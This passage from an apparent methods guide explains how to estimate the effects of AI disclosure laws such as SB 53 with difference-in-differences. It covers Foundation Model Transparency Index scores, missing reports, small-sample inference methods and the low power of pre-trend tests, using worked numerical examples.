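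The second case is plausible. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, an interviewee at a for-profit developer said that companies report nothing on their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if these help a product's adoption or business metrics, or if regulation requires them. Developers can also run evaluations without disclosing them. Google had published no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release.

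*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) provides an unusually clear case of a developer's disclosure changing while the underlying behaviour did not. It scored AI21 Labs on Jurassic-2, the same model the index had used seven months earlier, and the company's score rose by 50 points out of 100. The share of computing-power indicators it satisfied rose by 86 percentage points. AI21 Labs could have changed its usage policies in those months, but not the amount of computing power it had already used to train the model.

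A disclosure score is a fair outcome for judging whether a disclosure law such as SB 53 makes companies disclose, but not whether it makes them test more or makes their models safer. Judging those effects requires an outcome that doesn't depend on the developer's own reporting, such as an outside evaluator's log of the models it received before release.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index as a repeated measure

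The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, but its three editions differ in more than their average scores.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
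| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | 100 original | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the evidence | Research team | Developers | Developers for 7, research team for 6 |

In the latest edition, IBM came first, well ahead of Writer, which scored 72, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the industry evolved. Because the indicators changed, the averages don't form a series across editions.

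The 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 is much smaller in a fairer comparison. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, compiled their own reports in 2024 but left this to the research team in 2025. Without those two, the averages are 56.0 and 54.1, a fall of 2 points. That small change combines large changes in opposite directions. IBM's 31-point gain alone raises the seven-company average by more than 4 points, and Meta's loss lowers it by almost as much.

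Scores depend on who compiles the evidence, because a company can reveal things that outsiders couldn't find. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that information companies newly released during the 2024 scoring process added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, not far above the 2023 average of 37. In 2025, companies that compiled their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25.

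Some of that gap reflects differences between the companies themselves. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as open weights or a change log, so it should matter little who compiled the report. The companies that had submitted reports still satisfied more of these indicators on average, 4.6 compared with 3.5 for the other group.

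A change in scoring biases a difference-in-differences estimate only if it affects one group more than the other. If one of three treated developers loses 15 points because it stops submitting reports, the treated average and the estimated effect both drop by 5 points. Developers' replies to scorers can bias the estimate more subtly. In 2025, companies' responses to their draft scores raised final scores by about 10 points on average, so if a rule led treated developers to hire compliance staff, their scores could rise just because they argued better.

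To compare editions properly, an analyst would have to re-score them with the same companies, the same indicators, the same standard for awarding a point and the same kind of evidence:

- The nine unchanged indicators need the least work, but a nine-item scale is coarse, and a single disclosure moves a company by 11%.
- The 36 adapted indicators need re-scoring against one definition. Some became stricter. The old standard gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, while the new one asks which capabilities the developer specifically optimised for after the main training run.
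- The 55 new indicators are the hardest, because companies in 2024 weren't answering those questions. Silence in an old report may mean only that nobody asked, and scoring it as zero would create an apparent improvement.
- For a comparison that includes 2023, the evidence should be limited to what was public before the scorers contacted the companies.

Scorers also make mistakes. In 2025, two scorers working independently agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, then discussed the rest. If one person scores the old reports and another the new ones, a difference in strictness between them will look like a change over time.

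The 2025 indicators suit future work on the AI Act better than past work. The index team deliberately aligned the training-data indicators with the EU's template for public summaries, and it expects the legal duty to publish these summaries to raise scores from 2026. But the new indicators have appeared in only one edition, and a single pre-treatment period can't show whether the groups were already diverging.

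### Choosing a scale

Suppose the treated developers' average rises from 40 to 60 and the comparison developers' average from 10 to 20. In points, the estimate is 20 − 10 = +10. In logarithms, it is ln(60/40) − ln(20/10) = 0.405 − 0.693, or about −0.29. The change of scale reverses the sign here, whereas in the running example it only reduced the effect.

If both groups would have gained the same number of points without the rule, the treated developers would have reached 50, so the rule raised their result by 10 points. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the treated developers would have doubled to 80, so the rule lowered their result by 20 points.

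Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice doesn't matter. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of the scores in essentially three situations:

- The rule reaches developers as if at random.
- Without the rule, the distribution of scores within each group would not change over time.
- The population is a mixture of developers of those two kinds.

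None of these is likely for AI developers. Laws single out the largest companies, and disclosure has moved a good deal without them.

Their result also gives a way to check whether parallel trends could hold on every scale. Suppose that 10% of treated developers and 50% of comparison developers published no safety report before the rule, and that the comparison share then fell to 20%. If the whole distribution had moved in parallel, the treated share would have fallen by the same 30 points, to −20%. That is impossible, so parallel trends can't hold on every scale. Applied to American minimum wages, the check rejected the hypothesis that parallel trends hold on every scale for 2007–2015 but not for 2010–2015. With three treated developers, every share is a multiple of a third, so the check would detect only large violations.

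Yes-or-no outcomes avoid this problem in one sense, because if parallel trends holds for the share of developers that publish a report within 30 days, it holds however the analyst codes yes and no. The assumption can still be false, as the impossible −20% shows. For other outcomes, the analyst should choose between points and logarithms before seeing the results, then report both. Picking comparison developers with a similar starting score helps even more. If the group averages start out equal, the estimated effect has the same sign whether the analyst uses points or logarithms of those averages.

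A bounded scale can distort the estimate when developers start near either end. If treated developers start at 90 out of 100 and comparison developers rise from 40 to 60, the treated group can gain at most 10, so the estimate can't exceed −10 however well the rule works. In the 2025 index, every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log, and none earned the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Items that every company always earns or always misses add nothing to either group's change, so they don't affect the estimate in points.

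The distortion comes from items that only the treated developers had already satisfied, because only the comparison group can still gain on them. The analyst should drop these items for both groups, and should identify them using data from before the baseline period. Otherwise the remaining items will over-represent those that treated developers happened to miss in the baseline period and would have satisfied again anyway.

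### Missing reports that depend on bad results

A row can be empty because a developer released nothing, or because it released a model without a report. The second kind of gap is informative. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. So reports can be missing even from companies under a reporting law. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

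How much this matters depends on why the reports are missing. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) simulated panels that lost about 30% of their observations. When 40% of treated and 20% of comparison observations were missing at random, the bias stayed below 0.01 standard deviations. When units in both groups tended to drop out after a bad outcome, the resulting errors cancelled out. When only treated units did so, the estimate was about 0.05 standard deviations too low, a bias that more data would not remove.

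Those panels had 200 or 500 units, and the direction of the error may not carry over to AI developers. In the simulations a unit leaves after a bad outcome, so the data probably include the bad result but not the recovery, whereas a developer that withholds a bad report removes the bad result. Suppose the three treated developers all scored 40 before the rule and would score 75, 65 and 46 after it, an average gain of 22 points. Subtracting the comparison group's gain of 11 gives an estimate of 11. If the third developer withholds its report, the other two show an average gain of 30, and the estimate rises to 19.

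A reporting law can also produce the opposite error by making silent developers publish. Suppose that before the law one treated developer would have scored 25 but published nothing, while the other two averaged 47.5. The true average is 40, but the analyst sees 47.5. Once the law makes all three publish, the average is 62, so the apparent gain is 14.5 instead of 22, and the estimate falls to 3.5. The law looks weak because the lowest scorer was missing from the earlier average.

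The remedy depends on whether the outcome is disclosure or conduct. For disclosure, a release without a report scores zero, because publication is what is being measured. For conduct, the score is unknown, and the analyst can only calculate the estimate at its lowest and highest possible values. In the example with the withheld third report, that developer's score could be anything from 0 to 100, so the treated average after the rule lies between 46.7 and 80, and the estimate between −4.3 and 29. Here, one missing report out of three leaves the sign of the effect unknown, unless the analyst can recover the result elsewhere, for instance from an outside evaluator that tested the same model.

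## Estimating uncertainty with few treated developers

The estimate of 11 points needs a margin of error. Even if the data include every developer that the rule covers, so that there is no sampling error, chance events could have given the same companies different scores. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025), a survey of the statistical methods, makes the same point about German reunification. There was only one reunification to study, so the uncertainty is about how differently the economies involved might have developed after it.

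### The standard error in the running example

The estimate is the average of two gaps after the rule minus the average of four gaps before it. The noise in each gap has a variance of 64, and averaging independent gaps divides that variance by their number. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate due to chance, is therefore

√[64(1/4 + 1/2)] = √48 = 6.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it is 11 ± 13.6, or −2.6 to 24.6. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate. The same noise makes it hard for a pre-trend test to detect a trend that was already under way.

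This interval assumes that the noise is independent across developers and periods and has a known standard deviation of 12 points for every developer. With real scores, the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same few developers.

To do that, it helps to reduce each developer to one number, its average score after the rule minus its average before. In the invented data these changes are:

- treated developers: 12, 21 and 33, averaging 22
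- comparison developers: −4, 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 17, 22 and 29, averaging 11

The noise in one developer's change has variance 144(1/4 + 1/2) = 108. The three treated developers contribute 108/3 = 36 to the variance of the estimate and the nine comparison developers 108/9 = 12, so the total is again 48.

### Why clustered standard errors fail

Researchers usually cluster standard errors by developer, which allows each developer's noise to be correlated over time. When all treated developers start treatment at the same time, this amounts to estimating each group's noise from the spread of changes within that group. It works well with dozens of developers in each group.

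With only one treated developer, the regression fits that developer's change exactly. Its residual (the difference between the actual and the fitted value) is therefore zero, and the formula estimates the treated group's noise as zero. If the running example had one treated developer and nine comparison developers, the true standard error would be √(108 + 12) = 11.0, but the clustered standard error would be about √12 = 3.5.

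Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with no effect and 100 comparison units, then tested for an effect at the 5% level. A sound test would give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Treated units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 84% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 15% |

With one treated unit, the reported standard error is about a tenth of the true one, so almost any chance deviation looks significant. Adding comparison units makes this worse, because it shrinks the only part of the noise that the formula measures. With 1,000 comparison units, the rate of false findings would be about 95%. These simulations favoured the method, since the noise was normally distributed and equal in both groups.

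### Borrowing noise from comparison developers

If the treated developers are too few to reveal their own noise, the analyst can assume that it resembles the comparison developers' noise. Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, built a method on this idea. For three treated developers it works as follows:

1. Subtract the comparison average from each comparison developer's change. In the example this leaves −15, −10, −7, −4, −1, 2, 6, 11 and 18.
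2. Draw three of these residuals at random, allowing repeats, and average them. The result imitates the noise in the treated average.
3. Repeat this many times, or list all 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible draws.
4. Count how many averages are at least as far from zero as the estimate of 11.

The count is 36, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rule had no effect, is 36/729 = 0.049. That is just under the 5% significance threshold, but the method relies on having many comparison developers. With only nine, the comparison average is uncertain, and the procedure doesn't account for that uncertainty.

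A permutation test accounts for this. The analyst labels three of the twelve developers as treated, recalculates the difference between the groups' average changes, and repeats this for all 220 possible choices of three. In the example, 33 of the 220 choices give a difference of at least 11 points in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.15, three times the earlier value, although the data and the basic assumption are the same.

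Alvarez and colleagues recommend the permutation version because it remains exact with any number of comparison developers. It requires the noise in the changes to be independent across developers and have the same distribution for each. To test whether the effect is, say, 5 points, the analyst subtracts 5 from each treated developer's change and reruns the test. The effects the test does not reject form a confidence interval, provided the rule had the same effect on each treated developer.

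If the noise is also normally distributed, the analyst can use a simpler calculation. Pooling the spread in both groups gives a standard error of 7.0. The analyst then uses a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, because the noise level is estimated. The interval is 11 ± 15.6, somewhat wider than the ± 13.6 for known noise.

The number of possible assignments limits how small a permutation p-value can be. With three treated developers out of twelve, the minimum is 1/220, or about 0.005. With one treated developer and nine comparison developers, there are only ten assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, even if the treated developer's score jumps from 0 to 100. Alvarez and colleagues say a 5% test with one treated unit needs 20 or more comparison units. Conley and Taber's original formula has no such minimum. It gives a p-value of zero if the treated developer's deviation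 exceeds all nine residuals, but nine comparison developers are too few to justify that value.

### What the test means without random assignment

Statisticians first justified permutation tests for experiments in which the researcher picks the treated units at random. All 220 choices are then equally likely, and the test needs no assumption about how scores vary. Its null hypothesis is that the treatment had no effect on any developer, which is narrower than the hypothesis that the average effect was zero. If a rule raised some developers' scores and lowered others' by the same amount, the test could reject the zero-average hypothesis too often, because the rule would increase the spread of score changes among treated developers.

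AI developers were not selected for regulation at random. California's legislature would never have imposed SB 53's main duties on three small start-ups instead of the largest companies, yet that choice is one of the 220 assignments and has the same weight as the real one.

Without a lottery, the test is valid only if we assume that all twelve changes would have been independent draws from the same distribution had there been no rule. This assumption is stronger than parallel trends, which requires only that the two groups' changes would have had the same average. The p-value of 0.15 then means that a difference of 11 points or more would appear 15% of the time if the assumption holds and the rule had no effect.

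A small p-value is evidence against the joint hypothesis that the rule had no effect and that both groups' outcomes would otherwise follow the same distribution. It could be small because the rule worked, because the large developers were already improving faster, or because their scores vary more. Even a p-value of 0.001 would not rule out that the groups were on different trends.

One response is to permute treatment only among developers of similar size. Alvarez and colleagues favour this conditional test when an imbalance between the groups is likely to distort the ordinary permutation test. It is of little use for a law with a size threshold. If the three treated developers are the three largest, no other group of three matches their sizes, so the p-value is always 1.

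### When treated developers are noisier or quieter

The treated developers' data may well be more or less noisy than the comparison developers' data, for instance because a large company's average covers more releases. Ferman and Pinto (2015), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity*, point out that groups of different sizes inherently have unequal noise. Conley and Taber's method then rejects the null hypothesis too often if the treated groups are small and too rarely if they are large.

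Ferman and Pinto's correction estimates how noise depends on size. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, state their standard model, which for developers with n releases per period becomes

variance of a developer's change = a + b/n

The analyst estimates a and b from the comparison residuals, rescales each residual to the treated developer's size, and continues as in Conley and Taber's method. Under the earlier split of the noise variance, 108 is shared by a developer's releases and 36 is specific to each release, so the variance of a half-year's average is 144 with one release and 111.6 with ten. To represent a treated developer with ten releases, the analyst would multiply the residual of a comparison developer with one release by √(111.6/144) = 0.88, so a residual of 18 becomes 15.8. Alvarez and Ferman extend the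 method to rules with several start dates and derive confidence bands that cover all the event-study coefficients at once.

This correction can't capture differences in noise unrelated to size, and it needs many comparison developers. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (Lau and Li, 2025) found in simulations that the correction rejected true null hypotheses too often when there were few comparison groups, even though it used the correct relative noise instead of an estimate.

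With several treated developers, the analyst can avoid borrowing altogether. A t-test with unequal variances estimates each group's noise separately. A cautious version sets the degrees of freedom to one less than the size of the smaller group, which is two in the example, and the interval widens to 11 ± 30. A sign-change test subtracts the comparison average from each treated change, leaving 1, 10 and 22. If the rule had no effect and the noise is symmetric, each of these differences was equally likely to be positive or negative. Three differences have eight possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, which is the p-value here. According to Alvarez and colleagues, a sign-change test needs at least five treated units to reject at the 10% level and six at the 5% level.

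With only one treated developer, the analyst cannot estimate how noisy that developer's outcomes are, but can assume an upper limit. In *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster*, Hagemann (2020) asks the analyst to state how many times noisier the treated group could be than all but one of the comparison groups. The test shrinks the treated group's deviation from the comparison average by a factor that depends on this limit, and finds a positive effect only if the shrunken deviation still exceeds every comparison group's deviation. It needs at least about 10 comparison groups at the 10% significance level, 15 at 5% and 20 at 1%.

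Lau and Li's test works with as few as two comparison groups. It divides the estimate by the standard deviation of the comparison changes and, at the usual significance levels, compares the result with

√(ρ² + 1/m) × t

where m is the number of comparison groups, t is the usual critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and ρ is the limit on how many times larger the treated group's standard deviation can be than that of any comparison group. With the nine comparison developers in the example, whose changes have a standard deviation of 10.5, a single treated developer would need an estimate of about 25 points if its noise was no greater than theirs (ρ = 1). If it could be twice as noisy, it would need about 49.

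Lau and Li also apply the test to New York's 1911 gun-permit law, with one treated state and nine comparison states. An earlier analysis found that gun suicides fell, with a reported p-value of 0. In their reanalysis, the fall is significant at the 5% level only if New York's standard deviation was at most 1.03 times that of the least noisy comparison state. That is plausible, since New York had 9.2 million people and the largest comparison state had 3.4 million. But the conclusion now depends on an explicit assumption about noise, which readers can dispute.

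The tests by Hagemann and by Lau and Li assume that each group's result is approximately normal, which is reasonable for an average over many observations. A developer that publishes one report per half-year provides too few, so the analyst has to justify the assumption another way.

### Borrowing from earlier periods

An analyst who doubts that other developers' noise resembles the treated developers' noise can instead check whether the treated developers' gap after the rule is unusual compared with their gaps before it. This allows the noise to differ between developers in any way, but it assumes that the noise behaves the same way over time and that a shock in one period fades in later periods.

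In the first half-year after the rule, the gap was 19. If the rule had no effect, that gap is one more in the series 4, 19, 8, 9, 19, which averages 11.8. It is 7.2 above this average. The gap at t = −2 is equally far above it and the gap at t = −3 is 7.8 below, so three of the five periods deviate by at least 7.2 and the p-value is 0.60. The average includes the period under test because an average of the earlier periods alone would fit those periods too closely and make the new one look more unusual than it is.

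With four earlier periods, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5 = 0.20. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 earlier periods, so half-yearly data for SB 53 would have to go back to mid-2016, before Anthropic or xAI existed. Monthly data would supply more periods, but many would contain no release, and noise in neighbouring months is more likely to be correlated. Disclosure scores also probably varied differently in 2023 than in 2026, given how much the industry changed in between.

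### Serial correlation and shared shocks

The standard error is 6.9 if noise in one half-year is unrelated to noise in the next. It rises to 7.6 if the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.3, meaning a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring periods, 0.09 between periods two apart, and so on. At an autocorrelation of 0.7 it is only 7.0, because noise that persistent is almost a fixed difference between developers, which the method removes. Moderate autocorrelation raises the standard error more in longer panels.

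Estimating the autocorrelation from a short panel is harder than correcting for it. In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations with five pre-periods, the estimate averaged about −0.12 when the true value was 0.3. The bias arises because the analyst first subtracts each unit's average. The remaining deviations must sum to zero, so a high one has to be offset by low ones, which looks like negative autocorrelation. An analyst who used −0.12 in the running example would report a standard error of 6.6 when the true one was 7.6.

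A standard correction adds 1/(number of pre-periods − 1), here 0.25, and brings the estimate to about 0.13, still less than half the true value. This error makes planned studies look more likely to detect an effect than they are. For a study with 500 units and no missing data, the predicted chance of detecting the simulated effect was 93% using the uncorrected estimate and 89% using the corrected one, but the actual chance was 80%.

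Methods that use one change per developer don't require the analyst to estimate how persistent the noise is, because any persistence has already affected the changes. But if a method uses the comparison group to estimate the noise in the treated developers' changes, the persistence must be similar across developers.

Reducing the data to changes doesn't account for shocks that several treated developers share. Three large laboratories may react to the same lawsuit or hire the same outside evaluator. If their changes have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average rises from 36 to 36 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 57.6, and the standard error of the estimate rises from 6.9 to 8.3. A permutation test would not capture this increase, because most of its relabelled groups consist of developers that share no such shock.

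### Choosing a method

The numbers of developers and periods rule out many of the methods. In the table, "few" earlier periods means fewer than about 20.

| Treated developers | Comparison developers | Earlier periods | Method | Main assumption about noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 19 | Few | Lau and Li's t-test | Normal, with a stated limit on the treated developer's noise |
| 1 | 20 or more | Few | Permutation test | Same distribution for all developers |
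| 1 | Any number | About 20 or more | Comparison with earlier periods | Same behaviour over time |
| 2 to 5 | About 10 | Few | Permutation test or pooled t-test | Same distribution for all; also normal for the t-test |
| 1 to 5 | Dozens, of different sizes | Few | Ferman and Pinto's correction | Depends on size in a way the data can reveal |
| 6 or more | About 10 or more | Few | Sign-change test or unequal-variance t-test | Symmetric, or normal |
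| Dozens | Dozens | Any number | Clustered standard errors | Independent across developers |

When several methods are feasible, Alvarez and colleagues advise choosing first by how believable each method's assumptions are in the particular case, and only then by its chance of detecting an effect. They compared four methods in simulations with 30 comparison units and between 2 and 10 treated units. The permutation version of Conley and Taber's method detected effects most often, but the simulations gave every unit equally noisy outcomes, which that method requires.

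An analyst who can't decide between methods can report the largest p-value they produce. This keeps the rate of false findings at or below the stated level as long as at least one of the methods is valid, but including a very cautious method can make a real effect impossible to detect. In the running example, an analyst who assumes equal noise would report a p-value of 0.15. Without that assumption, the analyst would use the unequal-variance t-test and report 0.26. With only three treated developers, the estimate would have to be about 30 points to be significant at the 5% level under that test.

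## Testing whether trends already differed, and how much the test could detect

The confidence intervals calculated so far allow for chance, but not for a gap between treated and untreated developers that was already changing before the rule began. In the running example, a differential trend of γ points per half-year adds 3γ to the estimate, and no choice of standard error corrects for that. Analysts usually check for such a trend with a pre-trend test on the earlier periods. With only three treated developers and four earlier half-years, however, passing the test is very weak evidence that there was no differential trend.

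### Three ways to test the earlier gaps

The gaps before the rule were 4, 19, 8 and 9, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 8 points.

The most common check is to test each event-study coefficient separately. The coefficients before treatment are −5, +10 and −1. Each is a difference between two gaps, so its standard error is √(64 + 64) = 11.3. It is significant at the 5% level only if it is more than 22.2 points from zero, and none of the three is close to that. The drawback is that each extra coefficient adds another chance of a false alarm. With three, at least one would cross the threshold about one time in eight even if trends were parallel.

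A joint test asks whether all the coefficients could be zero at once. With independent noise of known size, it amounts to adding up the squared distances of the four gaps from their average of 10 and dividing by the noise variance:

(36 + 81 + 4 + 1)/64 = 1.9

Under parallel trends, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 7.8 and a 59% chance that it is 1.9 or more. The joint test keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, but because it checks for any pattern in the gaps, including zigzags, it is less likely to detect a steady trend than a test designed for one.

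The slope test looks only for a steady trend. It fits a straight line through the four gaps, whose time values lie −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 half-years from the middle of the pre-period:

slope = [−1.5(4) − 0.5(19) + 0.5(8) + 1.5(9)]/5 = 0.4 points per half-year

The standard error is 8/√5 = 3.58, where 5 is the sum of the squared time distances. The 95% interval runs from −6.6 to 7.4 and the p-value is 0.91, so the example passes this test easily, as it did the other two.

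### Placebo start dates

Another way to use the earlier periods is to pretend that the rule began sooner than it did and estimate its "effect" from pre-period data alone. Four earlier periods allow three such dates:

| Pretended first period of the rule | Average gap after − average gap before | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 12 − 4 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| t = −1 | 8.5 − 11.5 | −3.0 | 8.0 |
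| t = 0 | 9 − 10.3 | −1.3 | 9.2 |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), a real placebo effect must come from a violation of parallel trends, because no treatment was in force and the analyst assumes no anticipation. With AI rules, a significant placebo effect at t = 0 could also mean that developers were complying early.

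*Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025) describes a command that matches each effect with a placebo looking back over as many periods as the effect looks forward. In the running example, this would pair the effect of 14 points at t = 2 with the coefficient of 10 at t = −2. The gap therefore fell by 10 points in two half-years without any rule, which is not much less than the 14 points that the analyst would like to credit to the rule.

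A related test leaves out the last few pre-treatment periods, predicts them from the remaining untreated data and checks the errors. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) applied this placebo test and a joint test to 49 published political science studies. In at least six of them, the estimates for the pre-treatment periods made parallel trends look highly implausible. Seventeen of the original studies had shown neither the groups' averages over time nor an event-study plot. The 49 studies had a median of 317 units, so the tests had far more data than a study of AI developers will have.

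### What a pass leaves open

Multiplying the interval for the slope by 3 gives the range of bias it allows, about −20 to +22 points. The estimate is 11 points. A slope of 11/3 = 3.7 points per half-year would produce the whole estimate even if the rule had no effect, and that slope is well inside the interval. An analyst who tested that slope as the null hypothesis would also fail to reject it, with a p-value of 0.36.

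In his lecture slides, *Violations of PT*, the econometrician Roth discusses a published study by He and Wang (2017) of a Chinese programme that placed college graduates as village officials. The study found no significant coefficients before treatment and concluded that villages with and without the graduates had been on similar trends. The p-value for the hypothesis of no difference in trends was 0.81. Roth then tested two differences in trend that would each have biased the results substantially if they had continued smoothly after treatment. The p-value was 0.81 for both, so the test could not reject them either.

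In the running example, the earlier periods give a less precise estimate of the possible bias, 3γ, than the full data give of the effect. The standard error of 3γ is 3 × 3.58 = 10.7 points, while the standard error of the estimated effect is 6.9 points. A trend can therefore be large enough to create a convincing false effect and still be too small to detect in the earlier periods.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the size of the noise. If the analyst had to estimate it from the four gaps alone, the interval for the slope would widen to 0.4 ± 15, because a line through four points leaves only two degrees of freedom. A better method is to calculate a slope for each of the twelve developers and compare the three treated slopes with the nine others, using the permutation test or pooled t-test from the last section. If the estimated noise were again 12 points per developer, the pooled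 t-test would give 0.4 ± 8.

### Calculating the test's power

Power is the probability that a test detects a violation of a stated size. For the slope test, the calculation takes three steps.

1. Find the threshold. The test rejects parallel trends when the estimated slope is more than 1.96 × 3.58 = 7.0 points from zero.
2. Suppose a true slope γ. Estimated slopes then scatter around γ with a standard error of 3.58.
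3. Work out how often they land beyond the threshold. Ignoring the tiny chance of a significant slope in the wrong direction, power = Φ(γ/3.58 − 1.96), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

If the true slope equals the 7.0 threshold, half of the estimates fall above it, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true slope must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. That slope is (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.58 = 10.0.

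| True slope (points per half-year) | Bias in the estimate | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% (false alarms) |
| 2.0 | 6 | 9% |
| 3.7 | 11 | 18% |
| 5.0 | 15 | 29% |
| 7.0 | 21 | 50% |
| 10.0 | 30 | 80% |

If the trends differed by enough to produce the entire estimated effect, the test would miss the difference more than four times out of five. The difference would have to be large enough to produce nearly three times the estimated effect for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

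Using another form of the test doesn't help. The joint test reaches 50% power at a slope of 8.6 and 80% at 11.8, and the test with a placebo start date at t = −1 reaches those levels at 7.8 and 11.2. Checking each coefficient separately looks slightly better than the slope test, at 6.6 and 9.9, but only because it produces so many false alarms.

More developers would increase the test's power, but too few exist. To detect a slope of 3.7 with 80% power over the same four half-years, the study would need about 22 treated developers and 67 comparison developers. With the same three treated developers and an unlimited number of comparison developers, the smallest slope it could detect with 80% power would still be 8.7, which corresponds to a bias of 26 points. A longer pre-period can also increase power, but it brings its own problems.

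Large samples don't guarantee a powerful test. In simulations by Ghose Chowdhury, a joint test on 1,000 units detected a trend of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time.

The test's low power also means that a pass is only weak evidence against a differential trend. Suppose an analyst initially considers a slope of 3.7 and no trend at all equally likely. The test passes 82% of the time if the trend exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so a pass lowers the probability of the trend from 50% to 46%. The estimated slope of 0.4 is slightly more informative than the pass alone, and using it lowers the probability to 40%.

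### Roth's survey of published studies

To find out whether low power is a problem in practice, Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), searched three leading American Economic Association journals for papers from 2014 to June 2018 that contained the phrase "event study". He found 70 with an event-study plot, but dropped 43 because he could not get the data to reproduce the main plot. Another nine reported no standard errors, three did not measure their estimates from a pre-treatment period, and three did not interpret their estimates as causal, which left 12 papers.

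All 12 papers plotted a confidence interval around each coefficient, which lets a reader judge the coefficients one at a time but not together. Five discussed the significance of individual coefficients, and one reported a joint test. Several relied on looking at the plot without naming a criterion, and none reported how large a trend its data could rule out. Three of the 12 had at least one significant coefficient, so authors and editors did not treat one as disqualifying.

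Roth then examined what would happen if each study had a differential trend that its test could easily miss. For each paper, he kept the original number of periods and the original estimates of noise, including how the errors in different coefficients were correlated. He added a straight-line trend, first with a slope that the test would detect 50% of the time, then with one it would detect 80% of the time, counting a trend as detected if at least one pre-treatment coefficient was significant. For each slope, he calculated the bias in the estimated average effect after treatment and how often the usual 95% confidence interval would miss the true effect.

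A trend that the test would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the paper's reported effect, and sometimes larger. Trends that it would detect 50% of the time produced less bias, but in the most extreme case even that bias exceeded the reported effect.

The intervals also performed poorly. In the *Online Appendix for "Pre-test with Caution"* (2021), Roth repeated the exercise for only the first period after treatment. He also replaced the straight-line trend with random shocks that affected the treated and comparison groups differently. The table gives the median and range across the 12 studies.

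| How often a 95% interval misses the true effect | Violation that the test detects 50% of the time | Violation that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, straight-line trend | 9% to 76% (median 45%) | 14% to 98% (median 80%) |
| First-period effect, straight-line trend | 5% to 19% (median 10%) | 6% to 41% (median 17%) |
| Average effect, random shocks | 10% to 29% (median 19%) | 22% to 55% (median 38%) |

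A valid 95% interval would miss the true effect 5% of the time. The worst figure in the 50% column is for a 2018 study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya. If that study had a trend that its test would fail to detect half the time, its 95% interval would miss the true average effect 76% of the time. The first-period results are less severe because a trend has had less time to build up. The random shocks cause no bias on average but, like the shared shocks in the last section, make the estimates more variable than the standard errors imply.

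The same calculation for the running example gives 86% at a slope of 7.0, higher than for any of Roth's studies. This is partly because the two-by-two estimate uses the whole pre-period as its baseline. Using t = 0 alone as the baseline would give the average effect a bias of 1.5γ and an interval that misses the true effect 19% of the time, but it would raise the standard error from 6.9 to 9.8.

Roth uses a simple case to show why tests with moderate power give little protection against false findings. Suppose the rule has no effect, and the study estimates one coefficient before treatment and one after it, equally noisy. A straight-line trend pushes the two coefficients away from zero by the same amount in opposite directions, so it is equally likely to make either one significant. If the pre-trend test detects the trend half the time, the study therefore finds a false effect half the time,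 ten times as often as it should. The problem gets worse with more periods after treatment, because the bias from the trend keeps growing. Adding earlier periods reduces the problem, provided the trend was a straight line that far back.

He gives two caveats. First, his sample contains only papers that leading journals accepted and that printed an event-study plot. If researchers and editors tend to drop studies with significant earlier trends, the sample will include too many studies whose tests had little power. Second, his results for trends apply directly only to straight-line trends. He defends these as a natural benchmark because researchers who worry about differential trends often add a straight-line trend to their regressions.

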